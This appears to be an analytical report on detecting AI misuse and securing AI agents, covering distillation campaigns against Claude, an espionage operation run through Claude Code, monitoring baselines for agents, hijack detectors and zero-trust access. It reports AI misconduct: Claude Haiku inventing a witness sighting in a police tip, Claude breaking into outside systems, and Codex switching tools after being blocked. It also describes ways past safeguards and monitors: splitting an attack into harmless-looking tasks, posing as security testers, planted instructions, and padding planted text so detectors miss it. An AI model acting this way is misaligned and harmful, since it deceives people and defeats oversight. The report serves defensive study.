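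Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. These requests are among the hardest to recognise because real people wrote them for ordinary reasons. The table's figure of six requests per account per day for Moonshot comes from this traffic.

Attempts to obtain Claude's reasoning often exposed the campaigns. Anthropic normally withholds the full reasoning Claude produces before an answer, because it is especially valuable for training, and returns a coded reference instead. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text, which an ordinary customer has no reason to do. Alibaba added the same instruction to each request in its pipeline. Another company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, to see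 which would work.

These are all narrow, recognisable patterns. A competitor that wanted only Claude's final answers and varied its prompts would leave much less evidence for a provider to find.

### Hackers who said they were security testers

Cross-account detection also matters when each request is part of a larger attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

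The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2025 that the group also spread the work over many accounts and hid where its connections came from.

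Anthropic says the attack eventually triggered detection because it was sustained. According to Graham, the company uses both classifiers and rules that search for known patterns, and one of these prompted a human investigation. The investigation began within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Staff then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as they found them, so some accounts could have stayed active for more than three weeks.

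The median intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 investigations also went unnoticed for two weeks. The comparison reflects poorly on Anthropic, because it had the attackers' instructions to Claude, while a victim usually has only scattered traces. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long and suggested that any request to find vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately.

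Such a flag would have caught these operators, but it would also catch professional security testers and many programmers checking their own code. Their requests can be identical to an attacker's, because a test is legitimate when the target has agreed to it, and a provider can't tell that from the prompt. Persistence across many targets is better evidence of misuse, but it takes time to appear.

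Request speed was limited evidence of misuse. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. No human hacker works that fast, but a company running many coding agents in parallel might. The human operators kept Chinese working hours, paused for lunch and took national holidays off, which Anthropic used as evidence of who they were.

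Outside experts criticised how little Anthropic had published. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared these privately with partners. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that defenders who didn't receive them can't tell whether they were victims.

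Others questioned Anthropic's claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, noted that the report doesn't show how often people had to intervene or which tasks AI sped up. Klein himself said people had to build the framework that directed Claude, and this was the hardest part. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American service, and suggested they wanted to be noticed.

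These criticisms mostly concern how autonomous and how new the attack was, and they give little reason to doubt that someone misused the accounts. Saade's point does bear on detection, though, because if the group wasn't trying very hard to stay hidden, its discovery is weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a group that tried harder.

### Other companies' reports, and China's reply

Google disclosed in February 2026 that it had disrupted attempts that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning, as The Hacker News reported. Google's figure is less than 1% of Anthropic's total that month. The gap might reflect what the attackers wanted, how well each company searched, or what each chose to count. OpenAI has also accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

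In September the three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models and of spreading their requests across several providers so that no single provider would see the full pattern. The agencies recommend that providers, cloud companies and resellers compare their findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already work together on this through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

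The advisory has at least one error in its dates. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until late September 2025. The accusation may still be true, but the details should be treated with care, especially as the agencies publish little of their evidence.

Most of the public replies have come from the Chinese government. Its commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang,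 2026). The expert Chen and Zhang quote, Tian Feng, used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. But that doesn't address the more specific claims about false identities, stolen payment cards and forwarded conversations. Outsiders haven't been able to check those claims because Anthropic holds the account data.

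Providers also disagree about which customers to allow. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as 台灣產經新聞網 reported, while Anthropic refuses such subsidiaries. An account linked to Alibaba could therefore be legitimate at one provider and prohibited at another. If providers share lists of suspicious accounts, they need to include the reason for each suspicion, or accounts that break only one provider's rules will trigger false alarms at others.

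### Errors that the reports don't count

None of these disclosures gives a false-positive rate, and even a low rate can produce many wrongful bans. Suppose a provider has 10 million customer accounts and correctly bans 24,000 fraudulent ones. If it also bans 0.1% of the innocent accounts, about 10,000 customers will be wrongly banned, and nearly 30% of all bans will be mistakes. To keep mistakes below 1% of bans, the provider would need a false-positive rate of at most about 1 in 41,000.

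Anthropic may well do that good a job, since it says it blocks requests only when confident and sometimes asks customers it suspects to verify their identity first. A provider could publish how many banned customers appealed and how many it reinstated, but those counts would miss people who gave up or opened a new account elsewhere. Some honest customers also fail identity checks because they lack suitable documents or don't want to hand them over. Some proxy services use credentials stolen from real companies, so blocking a credential can cut off the company as well as the thief.

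The agencies' advice to subtly alter answers for suspected distillers could be worse for innocent customers than a ban. Unlike a banned customer, who can complain, a customer who receives slightly worse answers may never find out and could build a product on them. Distillers are better prepared because, according to the agencies, they already test answers for such countermeasures.

The number of undetected campaigns is also unknown. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February and more than 12.1 million over 14 days in July. These figures could mean that DeepSeek expanded enormously or that Anthropic missed most of DeepSeek's earlier traffic.

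When two investigators search independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Anthropic accuses seven companies in its September report and the US agencies accuse six, with five on both lists. If the searches were independent, the estimated total would be about 7 × 6 ÷ 5, or 8.4, which is close to the eight companies already on the lists. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. The estimate also doesn't cover smaller buyers that neither investigator was looking for.

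### The privacy cost

A provider has to compare all its customers' accounts to find the linked ones. To do this, it must keep payment details, network addresses, login times and some record of prompts for every customer, though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong. It has to keep this data for longer to detect slow campaigns. Many customers are companies whose prompts contain unreleased code or business plans.

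The data used to find misuse can also identify individuals. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. The same methods helped with attribution but could also identify a journalist or dissident who used a proxy because the service was unavailable in their country.

The forwarded conversations affected people who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic describes one request, passed on by Moonshot, from a user probably linked to the Chinese military who was analysing camera footage of a single tracked person. In another, an engineer revealed internal code and working passwords from several Chinese companies. Traffic from Xiaomi included names and contact details of hundreds of its users. If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot and Xiaomi were responsible for sending this material, but Anthropic examined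 some of it and published descriptions without naming the users.

Doing so served a public interest, because customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek had good reason to want to know that their conversations were going to another company, and Anthropic could hardly have found this out without looking at some of them. The case for sharing such material more widely is weaker. At the December hearing, Graham asked for better channels between AI companies and the government. In a written statement for the same hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez accused the Department of Homeland Security of keeping Chicago police records in violation of domestic espionage rules. Customers who share her concern might accept their provider checking for fraud but object to the government receiving the results.

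Providers could reduce the intrusion by doing the work in stages. Software can look for shared cards, timing and prompt templates without a person reading anything, and staff could then open conversations only from groups of accounts that score highly. When companies share information with each other, a list of network addresses or scrambled card numbers would often be enough. This would probably have worked for DeepSeek's shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. It would work less well for the espionage campaign, where investigators had to read the operators' requests to Claude to find out whether they were attacking anyone.

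## What happens to the baseline when an organisation's own agents are part of normal traffic?

A company's own AI agents change what normal activity looks like on its network. Harmless agents set off rules written for attackers. If the company loosens those rules or widens its baselines to stop the false alarms, it can also miss harmful behaviour. Giving each agent its own login and baseline reduces both false alarms and missed harmful behaviour, at least when the agent does a narrow job. This helps much less when someone hijacks an authorised agent with planted text, because the agent may keep using its usual tools. Trained detectors for hijacked agents can score very well on data like their training data, but those that researchers have tested on a second dataset did no better than chance.

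### Coding agents that set off rules for attackers

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of data from June 2026 on customers' Windows computers where AI coding agents triggered the company's detection rules. The table shows which kinds of rule blocked an agent's actions.

| Kind of rule | Share of affected machines |
|---|---|
| Access to stored passwords and other credentials | 56.2% |
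| Suspicious ways of running commands | 28.8% |
| Programs with a low reputation score | 4.1% |
| All others | 10.9% |

Sophos doesn't publish the number of machines, but it may be small. The smallest total that produces the first three shares is 73 machines, split as 41, 21 and 3, although some larger totals also fit. Sophos also doesn't report how many machines ran agents without setting off a rule, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from its figures. It describes the shift as "not large yet". Sophos sells detection products, which gives it a reason to present these alarms as rules working correctly.

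The most common credential rule blocks programs that decrypt a browser's stored passwords and cookies, a technique thieves also use. GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, does this so that the agent can operate the user's browser. Sophos considers GStack's behaviour almost certainly harmless but still thinks blocking it was right.

In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. Sophos blocked several attempts over ten minutes. Three seconds after the last one, the agent switched to a different Windows tool, which Sophos also blocked. Switching tools after a block used to be a good sign of a human intruder, because a simple script would have failed and stopped.

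A rule that looks for that sign catches as many intruders as before, but each alarm is now much weaker evidence of an intrusion. Suppose 60% of intrusions include such a switch, and it used to happen on 1 in 10,000 harmless machine-days. Seeing one would have multiplied the odds of an intrusion by 6,000. If coding agents raise that rate to 1 in 200, seeing one multiplies the odds by only 120.

Sophos couldn't confirm that all the activity was harmless. On one machine, Anthropic's Claude Code was running with a setting that stops it from asking the user's permission. It closed the browser, ran a script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the passwords saved in Windows. On another machine, the coding agent Cursor tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not determine what the script was for. An analyst would want to look at both cases, whoever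 was responsible.

### What a wider baseline lets through

A company can stop such alarms by exempting its coding agents from the rule. But then the rule also won't raise an alarm when an agent decrypts browser passwords because of a planted instruction. Sophos has narrowed one old rule because agents happened to format their commands as attackers do. It argues that other rules should keep blocking risky actions whether a person or an agent takes them.

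An organisation's own agents can widen a learned baseline without anyone deciding to relax it. Suppose a clerk in the records office uses a sanctioned agent under her own login one day in five, and it opens 200 records on top of her usual 40. The account's average rises from 40 to 80 records a day, and its standard deviation rises from 6 to about 80. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations above the average now goes off at about 320 records instead of 58. On a day when the clerk works alone, a thief could copy about 280 records without setting it off, compared with 17 before.

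A separate login for the agent would solve most of this. The clerk's baseline would go back to 40 records with a standard deviation of 6. If the agent's own count had a standard deviation of 14, its alarm would go off at 242 records, so a thief using the agent could add about 41 records undetected on the days it runs.

Many organisations can't do this yet. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the codes that programs use to log in. When five agents share a key, their activity appears in the log as one very busy user whose behaviour varies widely.

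### Baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation

*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* summarises a March 2026 talk by Matt Rittinghouse about a system at Salesforce, whose customers build their own AI agents on its platform. The system compares activity with three baselines: what is normal for the user, for the agent, and for agents in the organisation.

The system uses features such as how many database requests the agent makes, how many tables and records it touches, and how often anyone reads the fields it opens. It scores these in standard deviations from a baseline that it updates daily, then combines the results from the three levels. A new agent gets a warm-up period of about 14 days to build a history.

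Suppose a clerk in the records office who has never requested an adoption file asks the office's agent for 60 of them. This is unusual for the clerk, but the agent may handle adoption files for another team every day, and so may the whole office, so the combined score stays moderate. If the agent instead started reading staff salaries, which no agent in the office had ever opened, the deviation would be large at all three levels, for the clerk, the agent and the office.

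Salesforce tried a feature that measured the complexity of database requests and found it misleading. Agents write their own requests, so complexity mostly reflected the agent's design.

The system handles about 1.8 million prompts a day from more than 12,000 active agents and produces fewer than 30 alerts, or at most one per 400 agents, which analysts can manage. The low count does not show how many attacks the system detects, because a system that missed every attack could produce just as few alerts. The system also takes 12 to 24 hours to raise an alert, which could be too slow for an intrusion that spreads as fast as the one at Hugging Face.

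The three levels draw on the same activity, so one large, legitimate export can look unusual on all of them. The summary describes an anomaly on all three as nearly impossible by chance, which would be right if the levels were independent. If each level independently flagged 1% of prompts, all three would flag one prompt in a million, or about two a day. But if an alarm on one level gave each of the others a 50% chance of going off too, all three would flag about 4,500 prompts a day. Combining levels is still sensible, but a company has to measure how often they raise false alarms on the same prompt.

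### When an agent is easier to model than a person

Like a server's account, an agent with a narrow, repeated job is probably easier to model than any employee. If it checks incoming invoices, it reads the same few tables in much the same order, so its baseline can be tight enough to show even a small change. Salesforce found that baselines for agents produced fewer false alarms than baselines for users alone, and attributed this to customers usually building each agent for one purpose.

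A general assistant is much harder to baseline because its activity depends on what people ask. It might translate letters one day and search the whole archive the next. Otsuka and colleagues point out that agents lack a stable pattern of behaviour to compare against, because the same request can produce different actions and a configuration change can alter an agent's behaviour after someone has checked it. The owner can rewrite an agent's instructions in an afternoon and change every copy at once, whereas employees rarely all change jobs on the same day.

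The baseline may need a new warm-up period whenever the owner substantially changes an agent's model, tools or instructions. If those changes come every 30 days and the baseline takes 14 days to settle, the agent has no reliable baseline nearly half the time. Two weeks is only a rule of thumb, and no published study has established how long different agents need.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much unfamiliar tools weaken detection. They trained a small neural network to spot hijacked agents from the sequence of tools each agent used, along with general features such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' replies. When the network knew every tool, its ROC-AUC was 0.936 and it flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions. When they hid the tools' names, as if every tool were new, its ROC-AUC fell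 to 0.674 and it flagged 73.7% of harmless sessions.

A simpler model that ignored tool names scored 0.830 however many tools were new. In the researchers' comparisons, knowing the tool names no longer helped once about half the tools were new. Hiding some names at random during training prevented much of the damage. It kept the network's false-positive rate between 5% and 7%, although its ROC-AUC still fell to 0.794 when all the tools were new. These classifiers were trained on labelled attacks, but a learned baseline has the same basic difficulty with a tool it has never recorded.

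### Permitted actions with a changed purpose

Suppose the office's agent is allowed to read case files and send email, and does both every day. A letter arrives containing a hidden instruction to email the case file to an outside address. If the agent follows it, the agent is still reading a file and sending an email, but for a different purpose.

Carignan argues in *When Guardrails Break* (2026) that companies need behavioural detection for this reason. She works for Darktrace, which sells it. Her colleague Kellie Regan gives the example of an agent that normally reads customer records during US business hours, then starts listing files on another system and opening unusual outside connections. A baseline could catch that agent because it changes which systems it uses, but the agent that emails one case file to the wrong address hardly changes its behaviour.

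Some detectors therefore examine the whole sequence of events. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes an agent's history as alternating actions and observations, where an observation is what a tool returned. Planted text arrives in an observation, so a detector can compare what the agent did before and after it.

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) trained a small neural network to do this. Their dataset, AgentDrift, contains 12,536 artificial sessions in which agents handle email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. DriftNet reads each step's tool, inputs and result, and also checks whether the action involves someone outside the user's known contacts. That check matters because forwarding a document may be routine or theft, depending on who receives it.

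On tasks missing from its training data, DriftNet reached an F1 of 0.983. It made 26 errors, 12 of them missed hijacks. Given the size of the test set, that is a detection rate of about 98.5% and a false-positive rate of about 1.9%. It raised no alarm on 218 sessions in which the agent had read planted instructions and ignored them. It caught 93.2% of the cases in which the agent continued its normal work for a while before obeying the instructions, while a simpler detector caught 17.1%.

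Other detectors compare what the agent does with what the user asked for. AlignmentCheck, which Meta released in 2025, gives a language model the original request and a list of the steps the agent has taken. The model judges whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. It doesn't read the tools' replies, so it never processes any text planted in them.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDrift and on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded runs by real AI models. They also calculated what share of its alarms would be correct if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions. The table adds the same calculation for DriftNet.

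| Detector | Test data | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet | AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.9% | 51% |
| Neural network on tool sequences | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 10% |
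| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% |

Even 2% is probably far too high for an ordinary company. If attackers hijacked one session in 1,000, only about 5% of DriftNet's alarms would be real. This problem doesn't show up in published tests because they contain so many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases.

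The mix of harmless sessions matters just as much. A simple classifier in the study flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions designed to look suspicious. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should therefore expect lower precision than it would measure in a test on routine tasks.

### Detectors that learned the dataset

DriftNet's score depends heavily on its test data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that a single language model generated all the sessions. They had not released their code, so Abbasi and colleagues built their own version of DriftNet. It reached an ROC-AUC of 0.998 on AgentDrift but only 0.481 on AgentDojo, about the same as guessing. All five kinds of detector they trained on AgentDrift did equally badly on AgentDojo.

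Accidental clues in the data probably explain a lot of this. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless sessions and under 5% of the hijacked ones, so a detector could do well partly by looking for a date. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless one. The two datasets also differ in their tools, tasks and definition of a successful attack, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Campos had similar suspicions about network intrusion detection data.

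An attacker can also manipulate some of the clues. Several of the detectors relied on the length of the tools' replies, which an attacker can change by planting longer text. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each hijacked session, the neural network's detection rate fell from 68.2% to zero, and the rebuilt DriftNet's fell from 79.6% to 53.1%. They did not test whether agents would still obey the longer text.

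AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, with an ROC-AUC of 0.93, and it had no training on either dataset. This is the most encouraging result in the study because comparing actions with a request seems closer to the real question than counting tool calls. But Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that data in mind. The 32% precision in the table is also uncertain. It depends on 392 harmless sessions and could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 59%.

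The approach also has a weakness that better models may not fix. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and planted text changes the account number, the payment still matches the request. The monitor would need the supplier's real account number to detect the change.

A third kind of detector scans each tool's reply for planted instructions before the agent acts on it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often such detectors raise false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool replies in AgentDojo. An agent reads several replies per task, so the detector would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. Another detector, Horizon-Labs, flagged none of those replies. A buyer who tested the two only on emails and web pages could easily miss this difference, because false alarms on ordinary text didn't predict false alarms on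 tool replies.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

An authorised agent can also do harm when nobody has hijacked it. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) that its models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including a police tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia.

Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On July 18 the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page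 contained no description of a suspect.

Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, as reported in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it, and the police heard about it nine days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

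The website received one short message from a visitor with no account or history, so it had no personal baseline to compare the message with. If the site had recorded typing and pointer movements, it might have detected a machine, as the tests on AI browsing agents suggest. But that would not have shown whether the sighting was real, since a real witness might use an AI agent to fill in a form, and a person can invent a sighting without one. The best clue was in the text, because a detective who knew the case could have noticed that the police had published no description to match.

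Nobody has explained why the tip ended up as spam. The label kept a false lead away from detectives, but it also meant nobody looked into where the message came from. A filter strict enough to remove such vague tips would probably remove some real ones, and missing a witness could harm a murder investigation far more than spending a few minutes on a bad lead.

Anthropic could have seen much more, because its logs contained the instructions, the web page and the words the model typed. A person reading them could have seen that the model had no sighting to report. An anomaly detector might still have missed the tip, because filling in forms was a normal part of this test. A monitor that compared the action with the assigned task might also have missed it, because the task was to make up tasks and perform them. A simple rule to hold every form addressed to a police or government website for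 human review would have stopped the tip before it was sent.

Such cases are hard to find afterwards because there is so much material to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. Software selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. An earlier, smaller search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including one break-in. On September 9 Anthropic reported that the larger search had found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

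The false tip came to light 19 days later. This doesn't contradict the earlier statement, because Anthropic considers the tip much less serious than a break-in. But a search for break-ins could have included the transcript and still missed a polite message in a web form. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches behaviour like this.

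## What does zero trust add when the caller's credentials are in order?

Zero trust can limit what an agent with valid credentials can read or change, but it doesn't make the agent much easier to recognise. A stolen password that opens one day's casework is much less useful to a thief than one that opens a whole archive. The benefit depends on how closely an organisation can restrict access to what the current task requires, and there is none when that access is enough to do the harm.

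### From the company network to the single request

Companies used to rely mainly on a firewall around their internal network and trusted the computers inside it. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) points out that an attacker who gets past the firewall has fairly easy access to the internal network. Google therefore decided to end the special status of its internal network and move its company applications onto the internet.

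In BeyondCorp, Google's zero trust system, access depends on the employee and the device. Google keeps an inventory of devices and gives each one a trust tier based on its condition, and an application can require a minimum tier. BeyondCorp was an early large deployment of zero trust, and most Google employees now use it every day, according to Google's *A new approach to enterprise security*.

Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) wrote the standard description of zero trust, *Zero Trust Architecture*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They tell organisations to assume that an attacker is already on the network. They compare the area behind a security check to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed the checkpoint is trusted. A zero-trust design moves the checkpoints as close as possible to each file, application or machine, so that very little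 lies behind each one.

### One request for one record

Suppose a clerk's account at the records office requests a case record. The request goes to a gateway in front of the records system, which Rose and colleagues call the policy enforcement point. There should be no other way to reach the records. The gateway holds the request and forwards it to the policy decision point, which has two parts. A policy engine decides whether to allow the request, and a policy administrator carries out the decision.

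The policy engine combines several kinds of information:

- **Identity:** which account is making the request, and how did it log in? A password alone may not be enough.
- **Device:** does the computer belong to the office, and does it have the latest security updates?
- **Resource:** how sensitive is the record, and may this account open it?
- **Context:** are the time and place usual, are there reports of current attacks, and how has the account behaved recently?

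If the engine approves the request, the administrator signals the gateway to open a connection and may issue a credential for that session only. The engine can also grant less access than requested, such as permission to read a record but not edit it. It logs the decision whether or not it approves the request. The gateway monitors the connection, and the administrator can end it or pause it until the user logs in again.

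These checks work very differently in the three situations that this reference began with.

| Check | Thief's agent on the thief's computer | Agent on the clerk's own computer | Office's agent, misled by planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passes with the password, unless the office requires a second proof | Passes | Passes |
| Device | Fails if the office admits only its own computers | Passes | Passes |
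| Resource | Passes for any record the account may open | Passes for any record the account may open | Passes for any record the agent may open |
| Context | May fail because of an unusual place or time | Usually passes | Usually passes |

Zero trust therefore defends well against someone who has only a password. Once the agent runs on the right machine under the right account, most of the protection has to come from the resource check.

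Many systems do not make that check on every request. Rose and colleagues call for access decisions per session, and they accept that an evaluation made "sometime recently" may be enough. The office could examine the clerk's login and laptop thoroughly when she opens the records application, then let the application return any record she requests until she logs out. To reduce which records the account can reach, the office has to enforce its policy inside the application, record by record, because a gateway that checks her only when she opens the application leaves that access unchanged.

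### Where a behaviour score enters

The policy engine can use behaviour as one of its inputs. Rose and colleagues distinguish engines that evaluate each request alone from "contextual" ones, which also use the account's recent history. In their example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, and a contextual engine might send an alert if the number suddenly went above 100.

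This is the anomaly detection described earlier, with the same weaknesses. With the alert set at 100, an agent could add about 70 records to a normal day without triggering it. Rose and colleagues suggest that contextual engines can also deal with attackers who stay close to normal behaviour, but this works only if the attacker's behaviour still differs from the employee's in some feature the engine records.

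An engine can either require every check to pass or add the results into a score. Suppose the records office awards up to 40 points for identity, 30 for the device, 10 for time and place, and 20 for behaviour, and allows any request that scores at least 75. An agent on the clerk's own computer during office hours gets 80 points from the first three checks, so it would get in even if its behaviour scored zero.

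Raising the threshold to 85 would let the behaviour score block the agent. But if the behaviour check wrongly gave 1% of accounts a zero each day, it would also lock out about 10 of the office's 1,000 clerks. A perfect mimic would still score 100. The base-rate problem is also more serious here, because a false alarm interrupts a clerk's work as well as taking up an analyst's time.

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses AI agents to make access decisions and treats behavioural evidence cautiously. The agents that check identity, certificates and known threats can each refuse a request, while those that examine activity logs and security events can only raise or lower a combined trust score. This prevents one false alarm about behaviour from locking anyone out, but good credentials could also outweigh a correct alarm.

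The prototype made the right decision in 95.0% of cases in a test environment. At that rate, an office that judged all 40,000 daily openings separately would get about 2,000 of them wrong. Roy and colleagues say that a compromised agent could at worst block legitimate access. That claim seems too strong, because one agent combines the others' assessments and issues the final decision. Rose and colleagues warn about this part of a zero-trust system because whoever controls it can approve anything.

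### How much a perfect mimic can take

Suppose the records office holds 2 million records and every clerk's account can open all of them. An agent takes over one account and imitates the clerk's behaviour so well that no detector can tell them apart. The access rules permit all its requests, so in principle it can copy all the records.

Copying all 2 million records at 40 a day would take 50,000 working days, so imitating a permitted user slows the thief down. Wide access is still valuable because the agent can choose which 40 records to take each day. It can also stop imitating the user at any time, and at 100 records a second it could copy all 2 million in under six hours.

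Now suppose the office ties access to assigned work. Each clerk receives about 40 cases a day, with one record per case, and the system refuses to open any other record. The possible loss then has a simple ceiling:

records lost ≤ records the account can open per day × days until someone stops the agent

In the earlier example, the office needed about 71 working days of look-up counts to detect, with very few false alarms, an agent that added four records a day. Over the same 71 days, an agent restricted to assigned cases can take at most 40 × 71 = 2,840 records, or 0.14% of the archive, and it can't choose which ones. The system still hasn't recognised the agent, and a perfect mimic could continue after day 71, but it would get at most 40 more records each day.

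If the office relied on detection alone to limit the loss to 2,840 records, it would have about 28 seconds to stop the agent that copies 100 records a second, and few organisations investigate an alarm that fast.

The restriction also makes detection safer, because look-ups outside a clerk's cases fail but still leave the same evidence in the log. Without it, the office could watch for those look-ups, but this took about five days to expose the agent, which took about 21 records in the meantime. A cautious agent may stop after its first refusal and keep to the assigned cases, where its requests look just like the clerk's. There is then little evidence to detect it by, and the restriction's limit on the loss matters most.

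The ceiling holds only if the office protects the rule behind it. An agent using a clerk's account can get around the rule if the account can assign cases to itself or override a refusal by typing a reason. The ceiling applies to each account separately, so a thief with 100 stolen accounts can take 4,000 records a day. Thieves would also have more reason to target supervisors, whose accounts usually have wider access. Rose and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on accounts with access to what they want.

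### Harm within the permitted task

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to read the staff database. In the records office, a single case assigned to the clerk might contain a protected witness's address. The agent would need to open only that record, which the clerk is allowed to open.

More detailed rules can exclude some harmful actions from the permitted task. In an earlier example, planted text made the office's agent email a case file to an outside address. A rule that allows email only to people registered on the case would stop that. Likewise, a payment agent that can pay only the accounts on a verified supplier list would not pay a changed account number on an invoice. Enforcing these rules doesn't require judging whether the agent's behaviour looks suspicious.

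But someone has to anticipate each kind of harm and write a rule against it. The agent could use the right tool, record and recipient and still send a registered person a summary with a serious error, or pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived.

The records office is also an unusually easy case because its work already comes in separate assignments. A general assistant that searches for similar past cases may need access to most of the archive. Agents with narrow jobs are easier both to restrict and to baseline, so a general assistant tends to be hard to secure by either method.

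### A separate identity for each agent

An office can't give an agent narrower access than its user if the two share a login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about AI agents, notes that people often give an agent their password or run it under their account. The agent can then do anything the user can, and its actions are logged as the user's. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

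With delegation, a clerk could ask the office's agent to summarise one case without giving it her password. An authorisation server issues the agent a token, a digital pass that names both the clerk and the agent. The token lets the agent read only that case and expires after ten minutes. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, already supports much of this. The gateway checks the token, and the log records that the agent opened the case on the clerk's behalf. A careful design allows only what both the clerk and the agent are permitted to do, so neither gains extra access through the other.

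Short expiry times mainly protect against stolen credentials. OpenAI's agents found working credentials in a public dataset and used them against Hugging Face. Those credentials would probably have been useless if they had expired within hours. NIST also recommends tying a token to a secret key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

Neither measure does much to stop an authorised agent that follows planted instructions, because the agent holds the key and can request a new token whenever the old one expires. Software can also do a lot in ten minutes. Limiting the token to one case therefore protects the archive better than shortening the token's lifetime from ten minutes to one.

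Governments have started to recommend such measures. In guidance published with international partners, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges. CyberScoop reports that the guidance also calls for a cryptographically secured identity for each agent, short-lived credentials, and human approval of high-impact actions. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

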